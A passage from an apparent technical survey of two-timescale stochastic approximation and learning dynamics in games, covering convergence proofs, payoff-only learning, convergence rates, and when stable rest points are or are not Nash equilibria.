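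Separating the speeds can change whether learning converges. For example, if h = 3y − x and g = 2y − x, then x converges to 3y when y is frozen. Substituting this into the slow equation gives dy/dt = 2y − 3y = −y, so y converges to zero and x follows. But if both variables move at the same speed, the eigenvalues are about 0.5 ± 0.87i, and the pair spirals outward. The origin is stable only if x learns more than twice as fast as y. The theorem does not apply if y is fast and x is slow, because with x frozen, dy/dt = 2y − x has an unstable rest point at y = x/2.

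### The proof in two passes

The proof goes through the same run of updates twice, with a different clock each time. On the fast clock, update n takes time aₙ. To fit the slow variable onto this clock, we write its update as

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + aₙ · (bₙ/aₙ) [g(xₙ, yₙ) + M′ₙ₊₁]

Over a stretch of fast time T, the g terms move y by at most about T times the largest value of |g| times the largest ratio bₙ/aₙ in the stretch. This goes to zero because the ratio does. The noise terms bₙM′ₙ₊₁ form a series that converges with probability 1, so their sum over late stretches vanishes too. On the fast clock, the pair (x, y) is therefore an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of

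dx/dt = h(x, y), dy/dt = 0

Every solution of these equations converges to a point of the form (s(y), y). Within a bounded region, these points form a global attractor, so the limit set of learning lies among them, and xₙ − s(yₙ) goes to zero. The argument relies on the fast rest point being unique, because with two stable rest points for some y, it would not determine which one x approaches. It also relies on s being continuous, because if s jumped at some y, a tiny change in the slow variable could leave the fast one far from its target.

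On the slow clock, update n takes time bₙ. The average direction of y is g(s(yₙ), yₙ), the direction it would have if x were exactly on target, plus an error. Because g is Lipschitz, the error is at most L|xₙ − s(yₙ)|, which we showed in the first pass tends to zero. Over a stretch of slow time T, these errors move y by at most T·L times the largest tracking error in the stretch. The path of y therefore follows dy/dt = g(s(y), y) ever more closely. The right-hand side is Lipschitz because g and s are, so Grönwall's inequality applies as it does with one timescale.

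### Learning from one's own rewards

Leslie and Collins applied the theorem to players who need not know the payoff table, watch the others, or even know that they are in a game. Each player i keeps a strategy πᵢ and an estimate Qᵢ(j) of the value of each action j. In each round, the player draws an action j from πᵢ, receives a reward R, and moves the estimate for that action by the fast step:

Qᵢ(j) ← Qᵢ(j) + aₙ [R − Qᵢ(j)]

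The estimates for the other actions stay as they were. The strategy moves by the slow step toward the smooth best response, computed from the estimates that the player held at the start of the round:

πᵢ ← πᵢ + bₙ [βᵢ(Qᵢ) − πᵢ]

For example, suppose that in round 1,000 of matching pennies Row plays heads with probability 0.7, values heads at 0.2 and tails at −0.1, and uses the logit response at temperature 0.5. The fast step, n^−0.6, is about 0.016, and the slow step, 1/n, is 0.001. If Row plays heads and loses 1, the estimate for heads falls from 0.2 to about 0.181. The logit response to the old estimates puts probability 0.646 on heads, so Row's own probability of heads falls from 0.7 to 0.69995, a change about 1/350 as large as the change in the estimate.

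To apply the theorem, we freeze all the strategies. Player i chooses action j with probability πᵢ(j) and on average receives rᵢ(j, π₋ᵢ) for it, so the fast equation is

dQᵢ(j)/dt = πᵢ(j) [rᵢ(j, π₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(j)]

If every action has positive probability, each estimate converges to the action's true expected payoff from any starting value. The smooth best response ensures this, because rewards in a finite game are bounded, and the response to bounded estimates gives every action at least some fixed probability. On the slow clock we can then replace the estimates with the true payoffs, which gives

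dπᵢ/dt = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − πᵢ

This is the limit ODE of stochastic fictitious play, although the players here measure their expected payoffs by playing instead of calculating them. Here π denotes the strategies from which the players draw their actions, not the record of past play.

Leslie and Collins proved that the estimation errors go to zero with probability 1 and that the strategies are an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of this ODE. Together with the Lyapunov functions for stochastic fictitious play, this implies that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in every two-player zero-sum game and in partnership games with any number of players. For other games, they showed that if the estimates and strategies converge, the estimates are correct and the strategies form a Nash distribution.

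These results describe the limit, and the wait for it can be long. Near the fair coin in matching pennies, each action has probability 1/2, so the estimates approach their targets at rate 1/2 on the fast clock. Let k = aₙ/bₙ be the speed ratio, and treat it as constant for the moment. Linearizing the joint ODE for estimates and strategies gives eigenvalues that solve

(λ + 1)(λ + k/2) = ± i k/(2τ)

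For very large k, two of the eigenvalues are close to −1 ± i/τ, as in stochastic fictitious play. For smaller k, the estimates lag behind the strategies, so each player turns back too late, which pushes play outward. The fair coin is asymptotically stable when

τ (1 + k/2) > √(k/2)

At temperature 0.5, this inequality holds for every ratio except k = 2, where the two sides are equal. At temperature 0.1, it fails for all ratios from 1 to about 196. With step sizes of n^−0.6 and 1/n, the ratio is n^0.4, which passes 196 only after about 540,000 rounds. Until then, players near the equilibrium tend to spiral away from it, although by the theorem they eventually converge to it.

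Rare actions also slow learning. At the Nash distribution of the Prisoner's Dilemma at temperature 0.1, each player cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds, so the estimated value of cooperating moves toward its target at a rate of 1/22,000 per unit of fast time. A million updates provide 626 units of fast time, enough to remove about 3 percent of an error in that estimate.

Like Shapley's game, Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies has an unstable Nash distribution at some temperatures. Pemantle's theorem rules out convergence to such a point under stochastic fictitious play, but Leslie and Collins warn that the same argument does not work for their payoff-only algorithm. The strategy update is deterministic given the current estimates, so randomness enters only through the estimates, on the fast timescale. Their fluctuations shrink roughly in proportion to √aₙ, to about 0.016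 by round 1,000,000. The strategies therefore lack the steady random push that Pemantle's theorem requires.

Leslie and Collins think that a similar result should hold for their algorithm, but they did not prove one. They instead use the fact that the ODE in these two games also has an attracting cycle. Learning converges to this cycle with positive probability, so the probability of converging to the Nash distribution is below 1. This is a much weaker result than a proof that the probability is zero.

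### More than two timescales

The two-pass argument extends to any number of timescales by repetition. Leslie and Collins number the quantities from 1, the slowest, to N, the fastest, and require the step size of any slower quantity, divided by that of any faster one, to go to zero. With all the others frozen, quantity N settles at a value that depends on them. We substitute this value and let quantity N − 1 move while the slower ones stay frozen, and so on down to quantity 1. The slowest quantity then follows an ODE in which all the others are at their settled values. At every level except the slowest, the equation must have a unique globally stable rest point that is a Lipschitz function of the slower quantities.

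With steps of n^−0.6, n^−0.8 and 1/n, a million updates cover about 626, 75 and 14 units of time. The Robbins–Monro conditions leave little room for many more timescales, because steps of the form n^−ξ must have 1/2 < ξ ≤ 1. Five timescales with exponents of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 satisfy the theorem, but the speed ratio between neighboring timescales is n^0.1, which is only about 4 after a million updates and takes 10²⁰ updates to reach 100.

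Leslie and Collins assumed that the iterates stay bounded. Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, gave the first general conditions under which the iterates stay bounded for any number of timescales, N. They place 2N conditions on the ODEs. Half are the nested conditions on rest points just described. The other half apply the same nesting to rescaled equations, which describe the system far from the origin, and ensure that the iterates return from there. With three timescales, for example, a learner that must respect a constraint can estimate values fastest, adjust its policy more slowly, and change the penalty for violating the constraint slowest.

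The N-timescale theorem can be applied to games by giving each player a different learning speed. The fastest player always meets the theorem's condition, because it moves straight toward a single smooth best response when the other players are held fixed. The slowest player doesn't need to meet this condition, so two-player games always qualify. With three or more players, the condition can fail for the players in between.

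Consider a game in which all three players receive 1 if players 2 and 3 choose the same of two actions, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is the slowest and player 3 the fastest. If player 2 chooses the first action with probability q, player 3's logit response is to choose it with probability

β(q) = 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ))

Since player 3 has in effect already replied, player 2 follows dq/dt = β(β(q)) − q. At temperature 0.25, the slope of β(β(q)) at q = 1/2 is 4. The equation has three rest points, at about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, and the outer two are stable. Players 2 and 3 may settle on either action, so there is no function s to substitute into player 1's equation. Above temperature 0.5, the slope of β is below 1 everywhere, q = 1/2 is the only rest point, and the condition holds.

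Leslie and Collins expected partnership games with many players to have several rest points of this kind, so their convergence theorem for these games covers only two players when each player learns at a different speed. The version with a common speed for all strategies covers any number of players.

### Several fast limits, and noise with memory

Borkar's 2024 paper removes the requirement that the fast equation have a single limit. It uses invariant distributions, which are probability distributions over positions that do not change as the positions move according to the ODE. If a rest point attracts every path, the only invariant distribution puts all the probability on that point. A closed loop has an invariant distribution that gives each arc the share of time that a path spends on it.

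Over a long stretch of the run, the fast variable spends some share of its time in each region. Borkar proved that every limit of these shares is an invariant distribution of the fast equation with y frozen. The slow variable's velocity is then the average of g over such a distribution. There may be many such distributions, so the slow variable has a set of possible velocities at each position and follows a differential inclusion instead of an ODE. Its limit set is internally chain transitive for this inclusion.

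This result is more informative for some games than for others. In the three-player example at temperature 0.25, the invariant distributions for player 2 are all the mixtures of the three rest points, one of which is unstable. If we changed player 1's payoffs to depend on which action the other two settle on, the theorem would allow player 1 any velocity between those for the two conventions.

The equilibrium of the fast variables sometimes determines the slow motion completely, even if those variables never settle. Suppose two fast players of matching pennies each follow the gradient of their own payoff. Their probabilities of playing heads, 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, keep circling the equilibrium at x = y = 0 without reaching 0 or 1. Let a slow quantity move in proportion to Row's expected payoff, 4xy. Since xy averages zero on every circle and is also zero at equilibrium, the slow quantity moves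 on average as it would if the fast players had reached equilibrium. If its velocity were x² instead, its average velocity would be half the square of the circle's radius, and so would depend on which circle the players were on.

Which invariant distribution learning selects is still an open question. Borkar notes that the theory of small random disturbances suggests that it concentrates on the most stable attractors. But that theory applies only when the noise fades much more slowly than it does under the usual step sizes.

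Borkar also allows the noise to come from a Markov chain with finitely many states, whose transition probabilities may depend on x and y, but he still assumes that the iterates stay bounded. In *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved boundedness for two timescales with Markov noise, without projecting the iterates back into a fixed region. Their noise may range over an unbounded space. Their main step is to show that the fast variable never exceeds a constant times 1 + Y, where Y is the largest size the slow variable has reached so far. Earlier proofs compared the fast variable with the slow variable's current size, which these authors could not do with Markov noise. Convergence then follows if the fast and slow equations each have a unique globally stable rest point.

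In a finite game, the payoff-only algorithm stays bounded automatically, because its strategies are probabilities and its estimates are weighted averages of bounded rewards. The new result matters for learners that represent values by a weighted sum of features, since the weights could grow without limit. Mahadevan and colleagues used it to prove that one such method, which evaluates one policy from data generated by another, converges.

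### How fast the error shrinks

None of these theorems gives a convergence rate. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Pattathil, 2018) gave an early result for nonlinear systems, bounding the probability that the iterates stray from the ODE. More recent work has mostly bounded the mean squared error after n updates.

Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, assumed that the fast update contracts toward s(y) for every fixed y, and that the slow update contracts toward y* when the fast variable equals s(y). With fast steps proportional to 1/n^ξ for some ξ between 0.5 and 1, and slow steps proportional to 1/n, the mean squared error of both variables after n updates is at most of order 1/n^ξ. The best earlier bound for truly separate timescales was of order n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, the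 new bound with ξ = 0.9 lowers the limit on mean squared error after a million updates from 10⁻⁴ to about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The improvement comes from how the proof treats the noise in the slow update, and the learning rule is unchanged. Chandak collects this noise in a running average, whose variance shrinks in proportion to the slow step size, and subtracts the average from the slow variable. The resulting sequence is much smoother and easier to bound.

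Chandak also obtained a bound of order 1/n by making both step sizes proportional to 1/n. The speed ratio then stays fixed and must be large enough from the start, but the required size depends on the problem and may not be known when the step sizes are chosen. With truly separate timescales, the ratio eventually becomes large enough for any problem.

The contraction condition excludes many games in which learning converges. For ODEs, an equivalent condition is that any two solutions of the slow equation approach each other at some minimum exponential rate. In matching pennies, stochastic fictitious play satisfies the condition at temperature 0.5 but not at 0.4, although the Lyapunov function for zero-sum games proves convergence at both.

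Chandak left open whether the slow variable could reach a rate of 1/n while the fast steps shrink more slowly. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, found that this depends on how smoothly the slow direction varies with the fast variable's tracking error X. They studied a simplified system in which the slow direction contains a linear function of X and a remainder of size at most a constant times |X|^(1+ρ). A function with a kink corresponds to ρ = 0, and one with a bounded second derivative to ρ = 1. The slow variable's mean squared error is then at most of order

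1/n + 1/n^(ξ(1+ρ))

The tracking error typically has size n^(−ξ/2). Positive and negative errors largely cancel over time in the linear term, but a remainder such as |X|^(1+ρ) is never negative, so it does not cancel and shifts the slow variable away from its target by order n^(−ξ(1+ρ)/2). Squaring this shift gives the second term of the bound. Sarkar and Aggarwal used the same remainder to construct an example in which the error shrinks no faster than the bound.

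With ξ = 0.6, the squared error after a million updates is of order 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ when ρ = 0 and 10⁻⁶ when ρ = 1. The logit response is smooth, which suggests that the payoff-only algorithm reaches the faster rate near a stable Nash distribution if the slow equation's pull is strong enough. For slow steps of 1/n, the pull must exceed 1/2, which it does in matching pennies, where the eigenvalues have real part −1.

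For less smooth functions, Sarkar and Aggarwal restored the rate of 1/n by adding a variable on a third timescale, slower than X but faster than the slow variable. It tracks the average of the remainder, and the learner subtracts this estimate from the slow update. This works in their simplified system because the learner can observe the remainder. In most applications, s(y) is unknown, so the learner cannot tell how much of the slow direction comes from tracking error.

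Other researchers have obtained rates for games directly. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) recounts that the earlier payoff-only algorithm with two timescales had only asymptotic guarantees. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a related algorithm with a second layer of smoothing. In two-player zero-sum games without states, the number of rounds it needs to reach an error of ε grows no faster than about 1/ε, apart from a bias due to smoothing. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) proved that a two-timescale algorithm based on smoothed best responses reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, with no exploration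 beyond what smoothing provides.

Aiming for a Nash distribution instead of a Nash equilibrium introduces smoothing bias. With two actions and logit responses at temperature 0.1, a player at the Nash distribution could still gain up to about 0.028 by deviating. Lowering the temperature reduces this gain but can also make learning take much longer, as the calculation for matching pennies showed.

### What constant step sizes change

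Many practitioners keep both step sizes constant. With steps of a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, a million updates cover 10,000 units of fast time and 1,000 of slow time, compared with 626 and 14 for steps of n^−0.6 and 1/n. The effect of a bad start therefore fades much sooner, but the iterates never stop fluctuating.

Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, measured both effects for systems in which the fast and slow equations pull steadily toward their rest points. The influence of the start decays exponentially. If the slow equation pulls with strength 1, the slow variable's initial squared error halves about every 700 updates when b = 0.001. What remains is a mean squared error of order at most

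a + b²/a²

The first term comes from noise, and the second comes from the fast variable's lag behind a moving target. If the target moves by b·v in each update and the fast variable closes a fraction a of the gap, the gap settles at about b·v/a, and squaring it gives a term of order b²/a². With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, both terms equal 0.01, so the typical error is about 0.1, up to constants.

Making b smaller reduces the lag but may not reduce the first term. Lamouri and colleagues constructed a system in which both variables have a mean squared error of at least a constant times a, however small b is. It is less clear that the second term is unavoidable, because in their example the target keeps moving away from the fast variable, which violates their own conditions on the slow equation.

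The slow variable is more accurate in linear systems. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) proves that with constant steps the two variables converge to a joint stationary distribution, in which the slow variable's variance depends on its own step size and not on the fast variable's larger one. Smoothness probably explains much of the difference. By the same reasoning as for shrinking steps, a kink turns fast fluctuations of size √a into a slow error of the same size, while a smooth function turns them into an error of size a. In a simulation by Lamouri and colleagues, the slow error was well below their bound, which they suspect is because the simulated equations are differentiable.

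Averaging over time reduces the fluctuations but leaves the bias, which is the gap between the stationary mean and the rest point. Once the process is stationary, every iterate has the same expected value, and so does their average. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, calculated the leading terms of the bias for smooth systems with noise from a Markov chain:

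c₀a + c₁b + c₂b²/a

The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the update rule and the noise but not on the step sizes, and the remaining error is of order a^(3/2) + b³/a². Halving both step sizes halves all three terms, so we can cancel them, and remove most of the bias, by doubling the average from the run with smaller steps and subtracting the average from the run with larger steps.

This simple combination fails if the speed ratio changes between runs. For example, if b = a^1.2, the three terms are proportional to a, a^1.2 and a^1.4, and the same weights cancel only the first. Madhusudanarao and Singh derived weights that match these powers. Cancelling all three terms requires runs at four different pairs of step sizes.

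Constant steps also fix the speed ratio, so it may stay too small for the game. In matching pennies at temperature 0.5, steps of 0.01 and 0.001 work because the fair coin is stable at a ratio of 10. At temperature 0.1, the ratio must exceed about 196, so players using the same steps never settle near the fair coin. With the fast step still at 0.01, the slow step would have to be below about 0.00005, and a million updates would then cover only about 50 units of slow time.

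## When a stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and when it is not

The learning rule affects where learning settles, but the game alone determines the equilibria. Learners may therefore settle at a point where one of them could gain by changing strategy alone, or drift away from an equilibrium even if they start close to it. Whether either happens depends on the learning rule, whether the equilibrium is strict, and how the players' payoffs relate.

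### The rest points of three learning rules

The smooth best response ODE, dσ/dt = β(σ) − σ, is at rest exactly at the Nash distributions. Two other ODEs are common in finite games. One is the replicator equation,

dπᵢ(j)/dt = πᵢ(j) [rᵢ(j, π₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(π)]

in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to its current size and to how much more the action earns than the player's average payoff. The other is projected gradient play. Each player moves in the direction that raises their own expected payoff fastest, and if this would make a probability negative, takes the closest direction that does not.

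The replicator equation is at rest whenever all the actions that each player uses earn that player the same payoff. An unused action may earn more, but its probability stays at zero. Every combination in which each player uses a single action is therefore a rest point, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium.

The rest points of projected gradient play are exactly the Nash equilibria. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so if no small change in those probabilities raises the payoff, no large change does either.

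| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth best response** | One point near mutual defection at low temperature, asymptotically stable | Two fair coins, asymptotically stable |
| **Replicator** | All four cells, of which only mutual defection is stable | Two fair coins, stable but not asymptotically, and all four cells, unstable |
| **Projected gradient play** | Mutual defection, asymptotically stable | Two fair coins, stable but not asymptotically |

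Under the replicator equation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(1 + q), two certain cooperators never change their play. If both players start at 99 percent cooperation, they fall to 50 percent after about 2.5 units of time and then approach mutual defection without ever reaching it. Under projected gradient play, dp/dt = −(1 + q) until p reaches zero, so even two certain cooperators start to defect at once and reach mutual defection after ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time.

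### The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how types spread in a population, and much of the theory comes from there. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state the main link to equilibrium, which is known as the folk theorem:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
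- If a path that starts with every action in use converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The last two statements hold because an unused action that earns more than the average has a positive growth rate at the rest point. Near the rest point, even a tiny probability of this action grows exponentially, so the path cannot stay nearby. The growth rate is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian and equals the player's gain from switching to the action. For example, if Row cooperates and Column defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the eigenvalues are 1 and −2, because Row would gain 1 by switching and Column would lose 2. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the theorem also holds for a wide class of imitation rules, in which actions with higher payoffs always grow at higher rates.

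None of the four statements can be reversed in general. In particular, a mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable when a single strategy plays against copies of itself. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both use one shared strategy, which picks the first action with probability p, the replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

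and p = 1/2 is asymptotically stable. If the two players learn separately, the equations become

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

At p = q = 1/2 the eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, so any small difference between the players grows until they specialize in different actions. Each player's expected payoff then doubles from 1/2 to 1. The outcome of self-play therefore depends on whether the players share one strategy or learn separate ones.

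Hofbauer and Sigmund report a sharper version of the folk theorem for separate learners, in which a rest point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, for any number of players. Mixed equilibria can at best be stable without attracting nearby trajectories, as in matching pennies, where the replicator equation keeps the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjectured that in two-player games, an isolated equilibrium that gives every action positive probability can have this weaker stability only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, up to a rescaling of payoffs.

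### How a noisy rule can freeze at a non-equilibrium

By the folk theorem, the replicator ODE never carries players who use all their actions to a non-equilibrium. A noisy learner whose average motion follows this ODE can still end up at one. The rule by Börgers and Sarin mentioned earlier is the standard example. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after playing action j and receiving reward R, the player updates

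π(j) ← π(j) + bR [1 − π(j)]

and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − bR, where b is the step size. Action k gains bR[1 − π(k)] when the player chooses it and loses bRπ(k) otherwise. The expected change therefore works out to b·π(k) times the difference between the action's payoff and the average payoff, which is the replicator equation.

Any reward, however poor, makes the action that produced it more likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with all payoffs divided by 5, mutual cooperation earns 0.6. With b = 0.1, each round of mutual cooperation multiplies both players' probabilities of defecting by 0.94. If these probabilities start at 0.01 and nobody defects, their sum over all future rounds is only 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, for each player. The chance that neither player ever defects is about 0.72. The players therefore lock into mutual cooperation with at least this probability,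 although each would gain by defecting. The ODE from the same starting point leads to mutual defection.

Pemantle's theorem does not prevent this because, as noted earlier, the noise in this rule fades as the players' choices become certain.

Smaller steps do not always prevent freezing. With steps of n^−0.6, the probability of defecting during a run of mutual cooperation falls roughly like exp(−1.5n^0.4). These probabilities have a finite sum, so freezing still has positive probability. With steps of 1/n, they fall only like n^−0.6, so their sum is infinite and, with probability 1, a player eventually defects again. This rules out the simplest way of getting stuck, but it does not prove that the players leave mutual cooperation for good.

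A more reliable remedy is to keep every action in use. The smooth best response does this at any fixed temperature, so Leslie and Collins's payoff-only algorithm cannot get stuck in this way. Other rules reserve a small share of rounds for random exploration.

### Why regularized learning favors strict equilibria

The replicator equation belongs to a larger family of rules called regularized learning, or "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a score Yᵢ(j) for every action, which is the total payoff that the action has earned or would have earned so far. The player then uses the strategy that maximizes

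Σ Yᵢ(j)πᵢ(j) − hᵢ(πᵢ)

where the regularizer hᵢ is a convex function that penalizes concentrating on few actions. If hᵢ is the negative of the entropy, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Yᵢ(j)), and the strategies follow the replicator equation. If hᵢ is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the strategy is the point closest to the scores among all valid strategies. It then changes like projected gradient play as long as the set of actions in use stays the same.

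Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable under the continuous-time version of these rules. The result holds for any number of players and almost all finite games. Strict equilibria are pure, so an equilibrium in which even one player randomizes cannot attract all nearby paths while keeping them close.

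The proof tracks the scores instead of the strategies. An action's score grows at a rate equal to its payoff, which depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own. Each score's rate of change therefore doesn't depend on that score, so the flow has zero divergence. By Liouville's formula, any set of starting scores keeps the same volume as it moves. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore can't be asymptotically stable, because the scores around it (after removing a redundant coordinate for each player) would have to contract to a point, which would reduce their volume to zero.

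This argument does not rule out stable pure equilibria, because the scores can go to infinity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score for defecting keeps growing relative to the score for cooperating. A set of starting scores keeps its volume as it moves outward, but the strategies it represents all converge to mutual defection. Partly mixed equilibria also lie on the boundary, so the argument does not apply to them directly. For entropy-like regularizers, Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to the actions used at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is fully mixed in this smaller game, so the volume argument applies.

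They also proved that, under entropy-like regularizers, every asymptotically stable set contains at least one point where each player plays a single action. For example, if learning has an attracting cycle, the smallest asymptotically stable set containing that cycle must include a corner of the strategy space.

Real learners update in separate steps and with noise. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies regularized learning under these conditions, including the case where players see only their own rewards. Such a player can still estimate the payoff of every action in each round. The estimate for the action played is its reward divided by the probability of playing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. If an action has probability 0.1 and always earns 1, its estimate is 10 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which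 averages to the true payoff of 1. These estimates vary widely when probabilities are small, so the players also explore at random in a share εₙ of the rounds.

For example, steps proportional to n^−0.7 and exploration proportional to n^−0.35 keep the noise and bias within the limits that Giannou and colleagues require. If the constant of proportionality for exploration is 1, players still choose at random about 0.8 percent of the time after a million rounds.

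Players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium stay near it and converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and no other equilibrium has this property. The probability cannot be 1, because a few misleading rewards early on may push the players out of the neighborhood for good. Near a strict equilibrium, every player's payoffs favor the equilibrium action, so the expected update always points toward the equilibrium. The proof uses a measure of distance to the equilibrium that decreases under the expected update. With high probability, the total effect of noise and bias is too small to reverse this decrease.

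Their proof that mixed equilibria are unstable uses only one round of play. At a mixed equilibrium, two actions that a player uses receive different payoff estimates with positive probability. The next update then moves the strategy by an amount on the order of the step size, which takes it out of any sufficiently small neighborhood of the equilibrium.

This is a demanding definition of stability. In matching pennies, stochastic fictitious play converges to the 50-50 mix with probability 1, yet it fails the same test because a single round moves each frequency away from 1/2 by 1/(2(n + 1)). The volume argument is better evidence that regularized learning is not attracted to mixed equilibria. The positive half of the theorem does not have this weakness and is perhaps more useful, since it gives local convergence in any finite game with a strict equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also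 identified a property that all strict equilibria share, called coherence, which leads to convergence in finite time.

### Why smoothing makes room for stable mixed play

Under entropy regularization, a player uses the logit response to the actions' total payoffs so far. At time t, this equals the logit response to their average payoffs at temperature 1/t. This temperature falls toward zero as t grows, so the smoothing disappears.

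Smooth best response dynamics keep the temperature fixed, and the term −σ in the ODE makes old play count for less and less. This term also shrinks volumes, because a player's smooth best response does not depend on their own past frequencies and each free coordinate therefore contributes exactly −1 to the divergence. In matching pennies, which has two free coordinates, any set of starting points shrinks to e^−6, or about 0.25 percent, of its area after three units of time. An asymptotically stable mixed point is therefore possible.

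Shrinking volume does not guarantee stability, because a set can contract in one direction while it stretches in another. In the coordination game described earlier, the eigenvalues at the mixed point at temperature 0.25 are 1 and −3. Their sum is −2, as in any two-player game with two actions each, so volume shrinks, but the point is a saddle because one eigenvalue is positive.

With smoothing, players reach a Nash distribution and not an exact equilibrium. Leslie and Collins show in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that this limitation applies broadly to players who choose actions based on each action's estimated value. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in use have the same value, so the values alone do not determine how often to play each one. In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, each person goes to their favorite place with probability 2/3, but a logit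 player who values both places equally goes to each half the time. At temperature 0.1, a logit player chooses one place twice as often as the other only if it is worth about 0.069 more.

Players can also stabilize mixed play by extrapolating. In optimistic exponential weights, each player responds to a forecast of the other's strategy, which is the current strategy plus its latest change. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026) shows that this rule has the same rest points as the replicator equation, including the non-equilibrium corners. But in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many rest points, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if every action starts with positive probability and the product of the two players' constant step sizes, times the square of the largest payoff, is at most 1/6.

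In matching pennies, this allows equal step sizes of up to about 0.41. The players must see exact expected payoffs. If they forecast by adding half the latest change or less, fully mixed equilibria in zero-sum games become unstable. The pull toward equilibrium comes entirely from the forecast, and this pull vanishes in the limit of small steps, where the rule follows the replicator equation.

### Differential Nash equilibria and the game Jacobian

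In many applications, players choose numbers, such as prices or the weights of a neural network, instead of probabilities. Suppose player i chooses xᵢ and wants to minimize a cost fᵢ, which is a payoff with its sign reversed. Under gradient play, each player moves down the slope of their own cost:

dxᵢ/dt = −∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ

At a local Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by making a small change to their own choice alone. At a differential Nash equilibrium, the slope of each player's cost with respect to their own choice is zero and the second derivative is positive. (If xᵢ is a list of numbers, the matrix of second derivatives must be positive definite.) Any small change by one player alone then raises that player's cost, so the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) recount in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that in almost all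 games with smooth costs, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential Nash equilibrium.

For two players who each choose one number, the game Jacobian J has four entries. The diagonal entries, a and d, are the second derivatives of each player's cost in their own choice, with signs reversed. The other two show how each player's update responds to the other's choice. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, split these into a shared part s and an opposed part z, so that J has the rows

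(a, s + z) and (s − z, d)

In a potential game z = 0, and in a zero-sum game s = 0. The eigenvalues have the sum a + d and the product ad − s² + z², and both have negative real parts exactly when the sum is negative and the product is positive. We can therefore compare the conditions directly:

- A rest point is a differential Nash equilibrium if a < 0 and d < 0.
- It is asymptotically stable by the eigenvalue test if a + d < 0 and ad + z² > s².

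Stability depends on s and z because the players adjust their strategies simultaneously, whereas the equilibrium condition involves neither because each player considers only changes to their own strategy. Two small games show that neither condition implies the other.

### A stable point that is not an equilibrium

Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with costs

f₁ = −x²/2 + 2xy

f₂ = y² − 2xy

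Gradient play then follows

dx/dt = x − 2y

dy/dt = 2x − 2y

The only rest point is the origin. The eigenvalues there are about −0.5 ± 1.32i, so players who learn at equal speeds spiral inward from any starting point. But the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 stays at y = 0, player 1's cost is −x²/2, which is highest at x = 0 and falls as x moves away in either direction. Moving to x = 1, for example, lowers the cost from 0 to −0.5.

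Player 2's response keeps player 1 at the origin. Suppose the players start at x = 1 and y = 0. Player 1 first moves farther away, to about x = 1.18. Meanwhile, player 2 raises y, which reverses the slope of player 1's cost and brings x back. If player 2 stopped learning, x would diverge to infinity. The origin also loses its stability if player 1 learns at least twice as fast as player 2, as discussed later.

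Mazumdar and colleagues proved that such non-Nash attractors exist in ranges of games, so a small change in the costs does not remove them. They consider convergence to these points undesirable and suggest it may explain some of the difficulty of training generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

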